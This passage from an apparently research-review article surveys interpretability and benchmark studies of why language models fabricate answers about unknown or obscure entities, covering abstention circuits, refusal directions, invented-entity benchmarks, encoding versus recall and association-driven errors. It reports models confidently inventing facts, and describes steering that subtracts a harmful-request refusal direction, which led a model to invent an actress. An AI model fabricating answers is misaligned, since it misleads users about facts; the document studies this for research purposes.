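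A model can fabricate an answer about a person it does not recognise. Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to name Batkin's sport in the chat format, so it probably also failed to recognise him when it answered "pickleball" without that format. It gave an answer there because, outside a chat, there was little to make it apologise instead.

Recognising a name therefore matters most in models that otherwise tend to decline. Chat training creates that tendency, but some chat models have very little of it. The Bielik models that Brzezinka tested almost never declined, so they would have answered a question about an unknown athlete whether or not they recognised any part of the name.

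### What four names can establish

Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which dates from October 2024, and Anthropic has since released several generations of models. They say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. The four cases therefore show that the circuit exists, but not how many fabricated attributions it explains.

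Attribution graphs also take the attention weights as given, so they can't show whether recognising a name changes how strongly later heads attend to it. Ferrando and colleagues found this effect, among others, in Gemma 2. If recognition also affects what the model retrieves about Karpathy, an attribution graph wouldn't show it.

Lindsey and colleagues needed such strong interventions that they concluded they had found only part of the mechanism. Che and Li's results for Gemma 2 also suggest that other components contribute to the decision.

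A larger study could prompt a model to name papers by several hundred researchers, some well known and some obscure, and record the activity of the known-answer features without changing it. If that activity predicted which names led to made-up titles better than name frequency did, the circuit would probably explain many ordinary errors and not only the Karpathy case.

### Where other models decide

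Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the same decision in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured each model's preference before it produced any text, using

margin = highest score of a token that begins an answer − highest score of a token that begins a refusal.

If the best token for starting an answer scores 18 and the best one for starting a refusal scores 15, the margin is 3 and the model should answer. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched whether the model answered or refused.

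The unanswerable questions either had no definite answer or came with text that lacked the necessary information, so they test declining in general rather than name recognition. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it still favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% in Gemma 3 4B.

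Nguyen and colleagues searched for the components responsible by attaching an adjustable gate to every attention head and feedforward block. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then pushed all the gates towards open and, separately, towards closed. In a typical model, about 5% of components had gates that stayed open when pushed towards closed, or stayed closed when pushed towards open. The researchers call the components whose gates stayed open commitment-promoting and those whose gates stayed closed abstention-promoting.

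The components that promoted answering tended to come earlier. Even on questions that the models correctly declined, the accumulated contributions favoured answering until about 80% of the way through the layers, then turned sharply towards refusal. This order differs from the simplest description of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the model favours declining from the start and a known name removes that tendency. But Claude also had features that promoted an answer in parallel, so both accounts could describe a similar competition between answering and declining, with a different balance between the two.

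Amplifying the abstention-promoting components by up to three times reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions that they declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even with 1,000-fold amplification, the models still answered some unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the abstention signal arrives late and is often too weak. The moderate changes are better evidence for this than the extreme ones, because multiplying a component by 1,000 makes the rest of the vector negligible.

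The labels can also mislead. Removing the commitment-promoting components made the models switch from declining to answering more often (31.7%) than from answering to declining (3.4%). This can happen because the method sorts components by how differently they contribute to answerable and unanswerable questions, not by whether they favour answering overall. Some components labelled as commitment-promoting must therefore help the models determine when to decline.

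Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small classifier on the separate contributions of these components. It made the right decision 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin did. The models therefore have information about whether a question is answerable, but some of it is lost when the contributions are added into a single score. A model that fabricates an answer may still have detected the problem.

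### Whether different refusals share a direction

Models also decline requests that are harmful or too vague to answer. If all these refusals rely on the same internal signal, then training or steering a model to refuse fewer harmful requests could also make it fabricate more often.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared knowledge-based and safety-based refusals using 213 sets of four matched prompts. A set might contain a request for a non-existent person's phone number, an answerable version of that request, a request for private information about a real person, and a harmless version of that request. For each kind of refusal, they subtracted the average vector for the answerable prompts from the average for the prompts that call for a refusal to get a direction for that kind.

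The researchers compared the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Across three models and a retrained version of each, the similarity peaked in the early-to-middle layers, at between 0.70 and 0.79. The two kinds of refusal diverged mainly in later layers, where one became associated with uncertainty and knowledge and the other with safety and policy.

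However, the probes transferred better in one direction. Probes trained to detect refusals of harmful requests also detected refusals about unknown things with 80% to 86% accuracy. Probes trained on refusals about unknown things detected refusals of harmful requests with only 58% to 63% accuracy, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Refusals about unknown things therefore seem to involve both a general signal for declining and something more specific to missing knowledge.

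*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) reports a much smaller overlap. In Qwen3 4B, the direction for unknown entities had a similarity of 0.19 with the direction for harmful requests and 0.16 with the direction for ambiguous questions. Similarities with random directions were usually within about 0.02 of zero, so the overlap was probably not due to chance.

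Differences in method may explain much of the gap between the two studies. Son and colleagues used the same topics and nearly the same wording for both kinds of refusal, and kept only sets on which all six models refused and answered as intended. They also reported the layer where the directions were most similar. Itai and colleagues took trivia questions and harmful instructions from unrelated collections, and compared the layers where steering worked best.

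Even a small overlap may be enough for steering to affect both kinds of refusal. Itai and colleagues asked Qwen3 4B who played Susie Trenton, an invented character, in the film *When We First Met*. The model wrote in its reasoning that it did not recall the character, and it named no actor. When the researchers subtracted the direction for harmful requests in a middle layer, the model wrote in its reasoning that she was one of the main characters, and it credited the role to a non-existent actress, "Emily Lacey".

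The steering changed how the model described its knowledge as well as whether it answered. The model produced the phrase "one of the main characters" after researchers weakened a signal for refusing harmful requests. A model's claim to know someone, which we would usually take as a sign that it recognised the name, may therefore sometimes result from its tendency to answer. However, the directions overlap slightly, so the steering may also have weakened the signal that marked the name as unknown.

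Galeone and colleagues compared how Gemma 2 2B detects an invented name with how it declines to answer about one. A direction associated with detection was nearly perpendicular to a direction that promotes refusals, with a cosine similarity of 0.12. Even that similarity may come partly from the method, because the researchers built both directions from overlapping lists of likely opening words. Another direction, based on the difference between the model's vectors for real and invented entities, perfectly separated real entities from invented ones, but adding it reduced refusals.

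Turning the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction worked much better. It raised refusals from 13% to 60% on questions about plausible but made-up entities, such as the "Treaty of Valmora", and wrongly blocked only 1.8% of answers about real entities.

### Terms and events that do not exist

Questions about invented things make fabrication easy to measure, because any description of something that doesn't exist is false. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) invented 62,411 terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, keeping only those with no exact match in a public collection of more than 2.6 trillion tokens. Examples include "levamisole dermatitis" and the "Delta Air train crash". They tested 23 models on all or part of the set, asking either whether each thing existed or for details such as its meaning or location.

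The table gives the share of questions about invented works, places and events for which a model did not decline or point out the problem.

| Model | Asked whether it exists | Asked what it means | Asked for its location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 86% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 5% | 62% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9% | 19% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9% | 31% | 28% |

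The names are the same in every column, so familiarity with a name can't by itself explain the differences between the questions. When asked directly whether the things existed, GPT-OSS almost always answered that they didn't, but when asked for a location, it usually gave one. A question about where something happened presupposes that it happened. It also makes place names more likely answers, much as the Batkin question did for sports.

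Familiar parts of a name may still make a model more likely to answer. Gemma 3 12B placed the invented "Delta Air train crash" in North Tarrytown, New York, and gave it a second name. "Delta Air" and "train crash" are both common phrases, so the question could seem familiar, as in the experiments where people expected to remember the answer to a new arithmetic problem made of familiar numbers. Comparing names with familiar and unfamiliar parts, matched for plausibility, could test this.

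Some models replaced the entity in the question with a real one that had a similar name, and answered about that instead. For example, a model asked about "deathinducing excitation" could describe the death-inducing signaling complex, a real group of proteins. Jung and Gonen call this silent substitution. They treat it as an edge case, and their results don't show how common it is.

Declining did not always prevent fabrication either. Jung and Gonen checked 64 replies that their automatic judge had classed as declining to answer and found false or invented information in 17% of them. Qwen3 8B, for instance, correctly said that the Delta Air train crash was not a well-documented event, but then described a related incident in which a train derailment had supposedly grounded a Delta flight.

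Results for invented things seem to apply to obscure real ones as well. Across eight models and several types of question, the rate at which a model declined to answer about non-existent things correlated at 0.78 with its rate for rare real things and at 0.31 with its rate for common ones. But a low rate of fabrication does not always mean that a model is good at telling invented things from common ones. Llama 3.1 8B fabricated the least of the six models tested on the whole set, but it also declined relatively many questions about common things.

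Larger models were not consistently better. Llama 3.3 70B gave a location for 36% of the invented works, places and events, compared with 4% for Llama 3.1 8B. The larger model may find more associations in the parts of a name, or its training may have made it less likely to decline. Products that search the web before answering often avoid these errors, as Jung and Gonen noticed, but searching helps less with obscure things that do have a few pages about them.

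*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models coding tasks that were theoretically impossible or named plausible things that don't exist. Some models warned of a problem but carried out the request anyway, a stage between fabricating confidently and declining. These warnings accompanied 4% of the hallucinations from the two oldest models and 29% of those from the three models that hallucinated least. The study's interpretation is that models learn to notice a suspect request before they learn to decline it. The evidence is only suggestive, because it compares different models rather than one model during training, and the overall correlation was not statistically significant.

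### How often leading models answer anyway

The most recent large comparison uses difficult factual questions about real subjects, so it measures what models do when they lack an answer rather than how they respond to invented names. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from an independent evaluation company, defines

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined).

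The measure leaves out correct answers, so a model can't lower its rate just by knowing more. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest rate on the current list, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%, so a model evidently doesn't need to know very much to decline when it lacks an answer.

A model that knows many facts may still answer when it should decline. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model on the list, with 79% of answers correct. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so about 12% of its answers were wrong. It therefore gave a wrong answer to more than half of the 21% of questions it didn't get right. Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, ranked first for recalling facts but fifteenth for avoiding wrong answers, according to the news article *Behold Mythos!*.

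Overall scores have improved greatly in a year. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test, the best models had net scores only slightly above zero, so they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67 on the current version. Comparing these scores probably understates the improvement, because the current version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores.

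## Facts that are stored but not retrieved

We can't tell from a wrong answer on a factual test whether the model lacks the fact or has stored it and failed to retrieve it. The Karpathy error, for example, could have arisen either way. The familiarity hypothesis could apply in both cases, because it requires only that the model recognises the name and doesn't come up with the answer. But if models often fail to retrieve facts they have stored, then errors about obscure entities don't come only from gaps in what the models learned.

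### Separating encoding from recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They distinguished encoding (the model has stored a fact) from recall (it can answer questions about the fact). To test encoding, they gave the model the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appears, then asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. The passages averaged 116 words, so the model had a strong reminder of text it had probably seen in training.

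To test recall, they asked questions without the passage. One fact is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A direct question asks where Oasis first played, and a reverse question asks which band first played at the Boardwalk. Each fact had two wordings of each question. The model answered every question eight times, and its grade was

grade = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers).

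A fact counted as encoded if the grade was above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding tasks. It counted as known only if the grade was above 0.5 on all four questions. The researchers turned off extended reasoning for the encoding tasks, because a model might otherwise work out a fact that it had not stored.

The strongest models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall a quarter to a third of them without reasoning. The table compares facts from the most and least viewed Wikipedia pages. Its last row adds the reported gains from reasoning to the row above.

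| Gemini 3 Pro | Popular facts (top 20% by page views) | Rare facts (bottom 20%) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 |
| Encoded facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 |
| Encoded facts recalled with reasoning | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 |

Some of the difference between encoding and recall comes from the definitions. If a model had a 90% chance of passing any single test, and the tests were independent, it would pass at least one of two tests 99% of the time but all four only 66% of the time. Requiring a model to pass all four also magnifies the effect of popularity. Pass rates of 96% per question for more popular facts and 89% for less popular ones would produce recall rates of about 85% and 63%. However, a model usually gets two wordings of the same question both right or both wrong, so the real distortion is smaller. GPT-5 recalled 82.9%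 of its encoded facts when asked direct questions and 74% when asked reverse ones, so a substantial gap remains even within one direction.

### Verifying an answer that a model can't produce

When the models had to produce the answer themselves, nearly all did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. With four options to choose from, nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have stored the link in both directions but can't always retrieve it in reverse. The multiple-choice results may be weaker evidence for this than they seem, because a model that sees "Oasis" among the options can retrieve where Oasis first played and check whether it matches, which turns the reverse question into a direct one.

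Researchers had already found a gap between recognition and recall in much older models. Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, trained 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters on 600 sentences they had not seen before. To test recognition, Orhan checked whether each model predicted a studied sentence better than a new one. After one exposure, the models recognized studied sentences almost perfectly, even when the new sentence differed by a single synonym. They usually needed three exposures to complete a sentence from its first half. When one of the models then trained on news articles, its recall dropped sharply within about ten updates, while its recognition declined much less. The recognition test only compares probabilities, so it doesn't show that the model could have said which sentence it had seen.

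Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tracked the same gap using invented facts, such as a cure called Hoibalbali for a made-up disease. They trained eight models on paraphrases of 150 such facts and regularly tested whether the models could name the cure, confirm it and reject a false one. The models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. Later training on unrelated facts harmed their ability to produce the original facts more than their ability to verify them.

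When the researchers replaced an answer in the training text with a new one, the models produced the new answer but often still accepted the old one. A model's "yes" may therefore show only that it was trained on the question and answer together, which is close to what psychologists call familiarity.

Models can also accept a false combination because its parts are familiar. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, gave models lists of simple facts that each placed a person in a location, then asked whether certain pairings had been on the list. As each item appeared in more facts, the models still accepted nearly all the true pairings but accepted more false pairings of familiar items. The lists were in the prompt, so this is not evidence about stored knowledge. But it suggests caution in asking a model to check an attribution, because a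 fabricated one may pair a familiar person with a familiar work.

A model may also store the same fact in several places, each used for different kinds of question. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tracked 230 facts through the training of OLMo 3 7B in several formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If all formats used the same stored fact, a model that could retrieve it in one format should also retrieve it in any other format it had learned to handle. In 47.9% of the cases tested, it did not. In related models, the researchers found separate sets of attention heads and neurons for different formats of the same fact. For the official languages of countries in OLMo 2 7B, removing the set for one format cut accuracy in that format by 29% to 89% but changed the results for other formats or facts by at most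 8%.

So a model that picks the right answer from a list may lack some of what it needs to produce that answer unaided. "Stored but not retrieved" fairly describes its behaviour, but the cause could be incomplete storage as well as failed retrieval.

### The right answer among the likely outputs

Researchers can also look for unused knowledge in the model's token probabilities just before it answers. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) added up the probability of every token that could begin an accepted form of the right answer. They called a wrong answer a commitment failure if this total was at least 20%.

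In one example, the answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave a total probability of about 50% to tokens that could begin a correct answer, but split it among "Saint" (24%), "C" (13%) and "St" (12%). The model always took the single most likely token, so it chose the fragment "Mos", which had 31%.

Across nine instruction-tuned models, 16% to 47% of hallucinations were commitment failures. The table covers six of these models, which each answered 3,000 trivia questions.

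| Model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures, as a share of wrong answers | Those with a wrong first token, as a share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,559 | 16% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,054 | 28% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,018 | 33% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,659 | 47% | 10.2% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 2,751 | 16% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1,908 | 41% | 6.0% |

The figures in the last column are much smaller because in about 80% of commitment failures the model began with a correct token and then went wrong, such as writing "Adam Levine" when the answer is Adam Smith. The measure counts all the probability on "Adam" as support for Adam Smith, though some or all of it may have been for Adam Levine. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which makes the headline range closer to an upper limit on how often the right answer was available. The cases with a wrong first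 token, which make up 3% to 10% of errors, are better evidence that it was available.

Those cases also changed with model size. In small models, the right answer often lost because its probability was split among several spellings. In large instruction-tuned models, nearly all of the right answer's probability was on one spelling, but a wrong answer was even more probable. The average probability of the wrong token rose from 0.33 in the smallest instruction-tuned Llama model to 0.49 in the largest, but stayed near 0.3 in the base models. Large models therefore fail in these cases more because they give a wrong answer high probability than because they remember the right one weakly.

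In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could complete the right answer when given its first token. Across 16 open models, supplying this token corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers had at least two tokens. Random first tokens lowered accuracy.

A correct token also gives information away. Someone told that the 1900 Olympics took place in a city beginning with "P" could guess Paris without knowing it. To control for this, the researchers compared the right start with a wrong one that fit the same type of answer and that the model had considered about equally likely. Four models continued the right start more confidently than the wrong one on 60% to 67% of questions, against 50% by chance. This modest preference indicates that the cue sometimes brought out something the model had stored. Without the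 cue, Llama 3.1 8B rarely found the right start, because it was usually more confident in continuing its own wrong one.

### Recovering facts by reasoning

Models can sometimes retrieve a fact they can't recall directly by generating text before they answer. In the models with built-in reasoning that Calderon and colleagues tested, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and at most about 20% of those that were not encoded. This suggests that reasoning mostly helps a model reach facts it already has. Reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 points on direct ones, leaving a gap of about 2 points between them.

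This is surprising, because a question such as where Oasis first played has no intermediate steps to work through. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two reasons why reasoning helps. One is that extra tokens give the model more computation, regardless of their content. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on a set of difficult factual questions was 20.6% without reasoning and 26.2% when the researchers replaced its reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Writing the phrase only once helped less.

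The other reason is that related facts help the model retrieve the answer. The researchers extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest back to the model with reasoning turned off. It did considerably better than when it was given meaningless text of similar length. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model first gave the wrong name, but it answered correctly after receiving a list of the other kings. Mandler's passenger on the bus does something similar when he tries out contexts until he recognizes the man as the butcher.

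Recalling related facts can also mislead a model. On the same difficult questions, 41.4% of answers were correct when every fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Models probably recall more false facts and give more wrong answers on harder questions, but a smaller difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared several attempts at the same question. If a model knows only a little about a researcher, recalling the researcher's colleagues and topics might lead it to the right paper or to a more famous one by somebody else.

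*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on trivia questions and found that their default reasoning was not their best for recall. Telling them to think step by step could help, and reinforcement learning could teach them to retrieve more of what they had stored. The separate components that Elhelo and colleagues found offer another explanation of why reasoning helps. After they removed the components for one question format, step-by-step reasoning largely restored the answers, apparently by drawing on components for other formats.

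### Tip-of-the-tongue states

These failures resemble the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which people can't produce a word but feel sure that they know it. They can often give its first letter, and hearing its first sound may bring it back. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, looked for a similar state in six language models by giving them definitions and asking for the word. The models failed to produce 15% to 29% of the English words in any of 21 attempts. Among the failures that a multiple-choice test could clearly classify, the models recognised about 11 words for every one they didn't.

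One model, for example, answered "isolationism" every time the definition called for "unilateralism", but picked the right word from four options. When told that the word began with "u", it produced "unilateralism" in all 20 attempts. Across all the English failures, supplying the first letter raised success to 61.6%, compared with 11.2% when the model simply tried again. A wrong first letter lowered it to 4.8%. Xia and colleagues could not fully rule out that the model searched for any word that fitted both the definition and the letter.

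They also excluded proper nouns, so the study provides little evidence about names. When they tried the same cue on 300 facts that were not about words, it recovered only 2%. The apparent conflict with the results of Sok and colleagues may arise because a token often contains several letters or a whole word, and so reveals more than a first character. The 300 facts also included arithmetic, where a first character can hardly help.

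The models' reports about themselves match the human tip-of-the-tongue state least well. Models were no more likely to recognise a word they reported was on the tip of their tongue than one they reported not knowing. Among 14 models, the number of tip-of-the-tongue reports on the English words ranged from 4 to 1,468, though the number of words they recognised but couldn't produce differed only about fourfold. The models also rated beforehand how confident they were of recognising each word, as in tests of the feeling of knowing. These ratings barely predicted whether they would produce the word, while several measures of their probabilities and internal activity predicted this better than chance.

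In *Before the Word*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) looked inside three small models and found that the vectors they built from an object's description contained some information about its name. It was unclear whether those vectors differed when the model failed to name the object.

None of these researchers claims that models experience anything like the human tip-of-the-tongue state. Xia and colleagues claim only that a word can be available to a model without being accessible. Sok and colleagues use the human state as an analogy and don't propose a shared mechanism. Calderon and colleagues say they are not attributing human cognitive processes to models.

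A more important difference for the familiarity hypothesis is that multiple-choice tests measure whether a model recognises the answer, while the hypothesis is about whether it recognises the name in the question. A model asked about Karpathy might recognise him but fail to pick his paper from a list. It might also pick the right paper for a researcher it doesn't recognise, because only one title suits the field. Xia and colleagues found that models often infer answers this way. When they removed the correct word and offered a wrong one that fitted the definition, the models chose it 28% to 41% of the time.

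### How much missing knowledge explains

Missing knowledge explains few of the strongest models' errors about the rarer entities in Wikipedia. Judging from its figures, Gemini 3 Pro failed the strict recall test on about 40% of the rare facts without reasoning, but it had encoded roughly 86% of the facts it failed on. With reasoning, it failed on about a fifth of the rare facts, and it had encoded around three-quarters of those.

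Small models lack many of the facts. Gemma 3 1B had not encoded 85% of the facts in the Wikipedia test, compared with 23% for Gemma 3 27B. In larger models, a larger share of the remaining errors came from failed recall.

The same is probably true of large models when the subject is obscure enough. Even the least viewed pages in the test were Wikipedia articles, which training data usually includes, whereas many researchers and local musicians have no article. Davidson and colleagues tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models on stock-market prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For the least documented events, the models could neither produce nor verify the answer. With more coverage they could verify it but not produce it, and with still more they could do both. A half-known entity may therefore fall in the middle of this range, with enough coverage to leave traces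 but too little for reliable recall.

These studies show that models often fail to retrieve facts they have stored, which is one form of the state the familiarity hypothesis requires. They don't show that recognising the name made the model answer, because none of them measured a recognition signal for the name. Researchers could measure one in the open Gemma 3 models by comparing known-entity features on facts the model recalls, facts it has encoded but can't recall, and facts it never encoded.

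## How a stronger association produces the wrong answer

A model may give a false answer because it retrieves something that is strongly associated with the name but doesn't answer the question. Texts about Barack Obama often mention Chicago, where he lived and worked, so a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". On this account, the error comes from what the model learned to associate with the name, and recognizing the name alone would not produce it.

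The example comes from Cheang and colleagues, who argue that the same link can produce both true and false statements. Their example of a true statement, that Obama studied in Chicago, is itself a mistake of this kind, because he taught law there but studied elsewhere.

### Sorting errors by their dependence on the name

Cheang and colleagues built 12,293 sentence-completion prompts from Wikidata and used them to test the base versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The correct completion was always a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, so the Obama example illustrates the idea but isn't part of the data.

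To find out whether a wrong answer depended on the person, they ran the prompt again and blocked attention to the name, so that the rest of the prompt could not draw on it. They then measured how far the output probabilities had moved, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the probabilities from the two runs and M is the average of P and Q, then

divergence = ½ × KL(P, M) + ½ × KL(Q, M),

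where KL(P, M) is the sum of P × log(P / M) over all tokens. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for probabilities that don't overlap at all.

Suppose only two cities are possible. If a model gives Chicago a probability of 80% when it can read the name and 20% when it can't, the divergence is 0.28, so the answer depends heavily on the name. If it gives Portland 50% with the name and 40% without it, the divergence is about 0.007, so the answer hardly depends on the name.

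The researchers called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise. This cut-off is strict, since even some correct answers fall below it. The unassociated group therefore includes both guesses and errors that depend moderately on the name.

Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. Associated hallucinations made up 16% of its wrong answers and 14% of Mistral's. The mix of answers changed greatly with the person's popularity, which the researchers measured by monthly Wikipedia page views. The last row of the table is calculated from the rows above it.

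| Llama 3 8B's answers | Least popular people | Most popular people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Associated errors | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated errors | 94% | 34% |
| Associated errors as a share of all errors | about 1% | 29% |

Associated errors probably become more common as a person's popularity increases because the model has stored more about that person, including more that could mislead it. Cheang and colleagues suggest that these errors may be a substantial share of the errors users see, since people often ask about well-known subjects. By these figures, they would still be a minority, because most errors about even the most popular people were unassociated.

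### What the labels build in

Associated errors closely resembled correct answers in most of the internal measurements. In both, blocking attention to the name in the middle layers greatly changed the output, as did disturbing the vectors at the name or the last position. These interventions had weaker effects on unassociated errors.

Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that the attention result partly follows from the labels, because they had sorted the errors by blocking the same attention. They treat the other two interventions as independent confirmation, but one of these, disturbing the name's vectors, also overlaps with the labelling, because it can affect the answer only if later positions attend to the name.

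The similarity between vectors at the last position doesn't distinguish correct answers from associated errors either. By layer 25, the average cosine similarity was about 0.2 within each of these groups, compared with 0.5 among unassociated errors. If little information from the name reaches the last position, the vectors there should resemble each other more, because they mostly reflect the wording that the prompts share.

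Popularity is better evidence because it doesn't come from the model. The norms of the subject representations are also fairly independent, since the researchers measured them without blocking anything. A vector's norm is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Names in associated errors had nearly the same average norm as names in correct answers, while names in unassociated errors had a norm about 5% smaller in layers 10 to 15. The inputs to the feedforward blocks at these names also lined up less well with the main directions in the blocks' weights, which Cheang and colleagues take as a sign that the model had learned the names less thoroughly.

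Earlier work had linked larger norms to entities that are common in training, so the norm may partly measure familiarity. If so, associated errors happen mostly with familiar names, and the norm would be large whether or not it caused them.

### Detecting errors and training models to decline

Cheang and colleagues then tested whether several types of detector could separate wrong answers from correct ones. They trained the internal probes on 1,000 answers of each kind. The table gives AUROC scores for Llama 3 8B, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

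| Information used | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Vector at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Vector at the last position | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Page views of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |

The detectors' high scores for unassociated errors may largely come from picking out obscure people, since page views alone reached 0.87. For associated errors, page views and the answer's probability were useless. The internal vectors did somewhat better, so they carry a little information about whether a recalled answer is true. At a cut-off of 0.5, the best probe caught 60% of associated errors but also flagged 32% of correct answers. It caught 87% of unassociated errors and flagged under 8% of correct answers.

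Some of the missing information may become available only after the model has written its answer. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) describes two internal signals of truth, one that depends on the flow of information from question to answer and one that comes from the generated answer itself. Still, hidden states may add little to what can be learned from the output. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) added hidden states to a detector that combined several output-based measures, and AUROC rose by only 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones.

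*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) similarly divides errors by how a model responds when a question is repeated. It separates transient errors, where missing knowledge leads to a different answer each time, from stubborn ones, where the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. Asking again exposes transient errors but makes stubborn ones look like reliable knowledge.

Cheang and colleagues also trained models to decline questions they had answered wrongly. Each training run used 1,000 questions that had produced one type of error, paired with refusals, and 1,000 that the model had answered correctly, paired with its original answers. After training on unassociated errors, Llama declined 82% of new questions that had produced errors of that type. After training on associated errors, it declined only 33% of new questions that had produced associated errors, and 23.5% of those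 that had produced unassociated ones.

Training on unassociated errors also made the model decline to answer 28% of the questions that had produced associated errors and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. It had therefore not learned to distinguish associated errors from correct answers. The researchers propose that unassociated errors share an internal pattern that the model can learn to respond to, while associated errors vary as widely as the facts they resemble.

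### Stronger associations with equally familiar names

The people in these categories differ in fame and in how strongly the model links them to other things. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* by inventing 20,000 people. They trained small models on the biographies of half of them and kept the rest for testing. Each biography gave six facts, such as a birth city and an employer. The researchers set the probability that a person's surname determined an attribute, much as a surname ending in "kov" suggests a Russian birthplace, and otherwise chose the attribute at random.

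As this correlation grew stronger, most of the error detectors became much less accurate. Training the models to say "I don't know" also worked less well. They declined fewer questions about people they had never seen and correctly answered fewer questions about people they had seen. The lost accuracy came almost entirely from declining questions they should have answered. Models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters all showed this decline.

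At every correlation strength, the unseen people's names came from the same distribution as the known people's, so familiarity with the parts of a name can't easily explain why the models became more likely to answer. The correlation changed how well a surname predicted facts about its owner. This is the clearest evidence here that an association can affect whether a model answers as well as what it says, although the models were small and the biographies artificial.

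Relying on the surname also makes some sense. If a surname correctly predicts the birth city 90% of the time, guessing from it will be right for about nine in ten new people from the same population, so there is good reason for the model's confidence even though it gets the exceptions wrong.

Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two smaller open models, using difficult factual questions. They measured association by how often Wikipedia articles mentioned the entities in the question and the answer together:

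overlap = articles mentioning both / articles mentioning either.

Models were more confident and more consistent when the overlap was high. Detectors for the two smaller models did barely better than chance in the group with the highest overlap. This part of the study is correlational because the researchers could not vary the overlap.

When asked which academic society had elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020, the model answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The wrong society's overlap with "computer scientist" was 0.0785, about eight times the right one's. Its overlap with Adve's name was only 0.0006, so the strong association came from her profession. Researchers who blocked attention only to her name, as Cheang and colleagues did, might classify the error as unassociated even though a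 strong association had produced it.

### Knowledge overshadowing

In the Adve example, a common phrase in the question favours an answer that doesn't fit the particular person. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, studied errors of this sort and gave them a formal definition. If a prompt contains two conditions, A and B, then A overshadows B when

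p(answer | A and B) ≈ p(answer | A).

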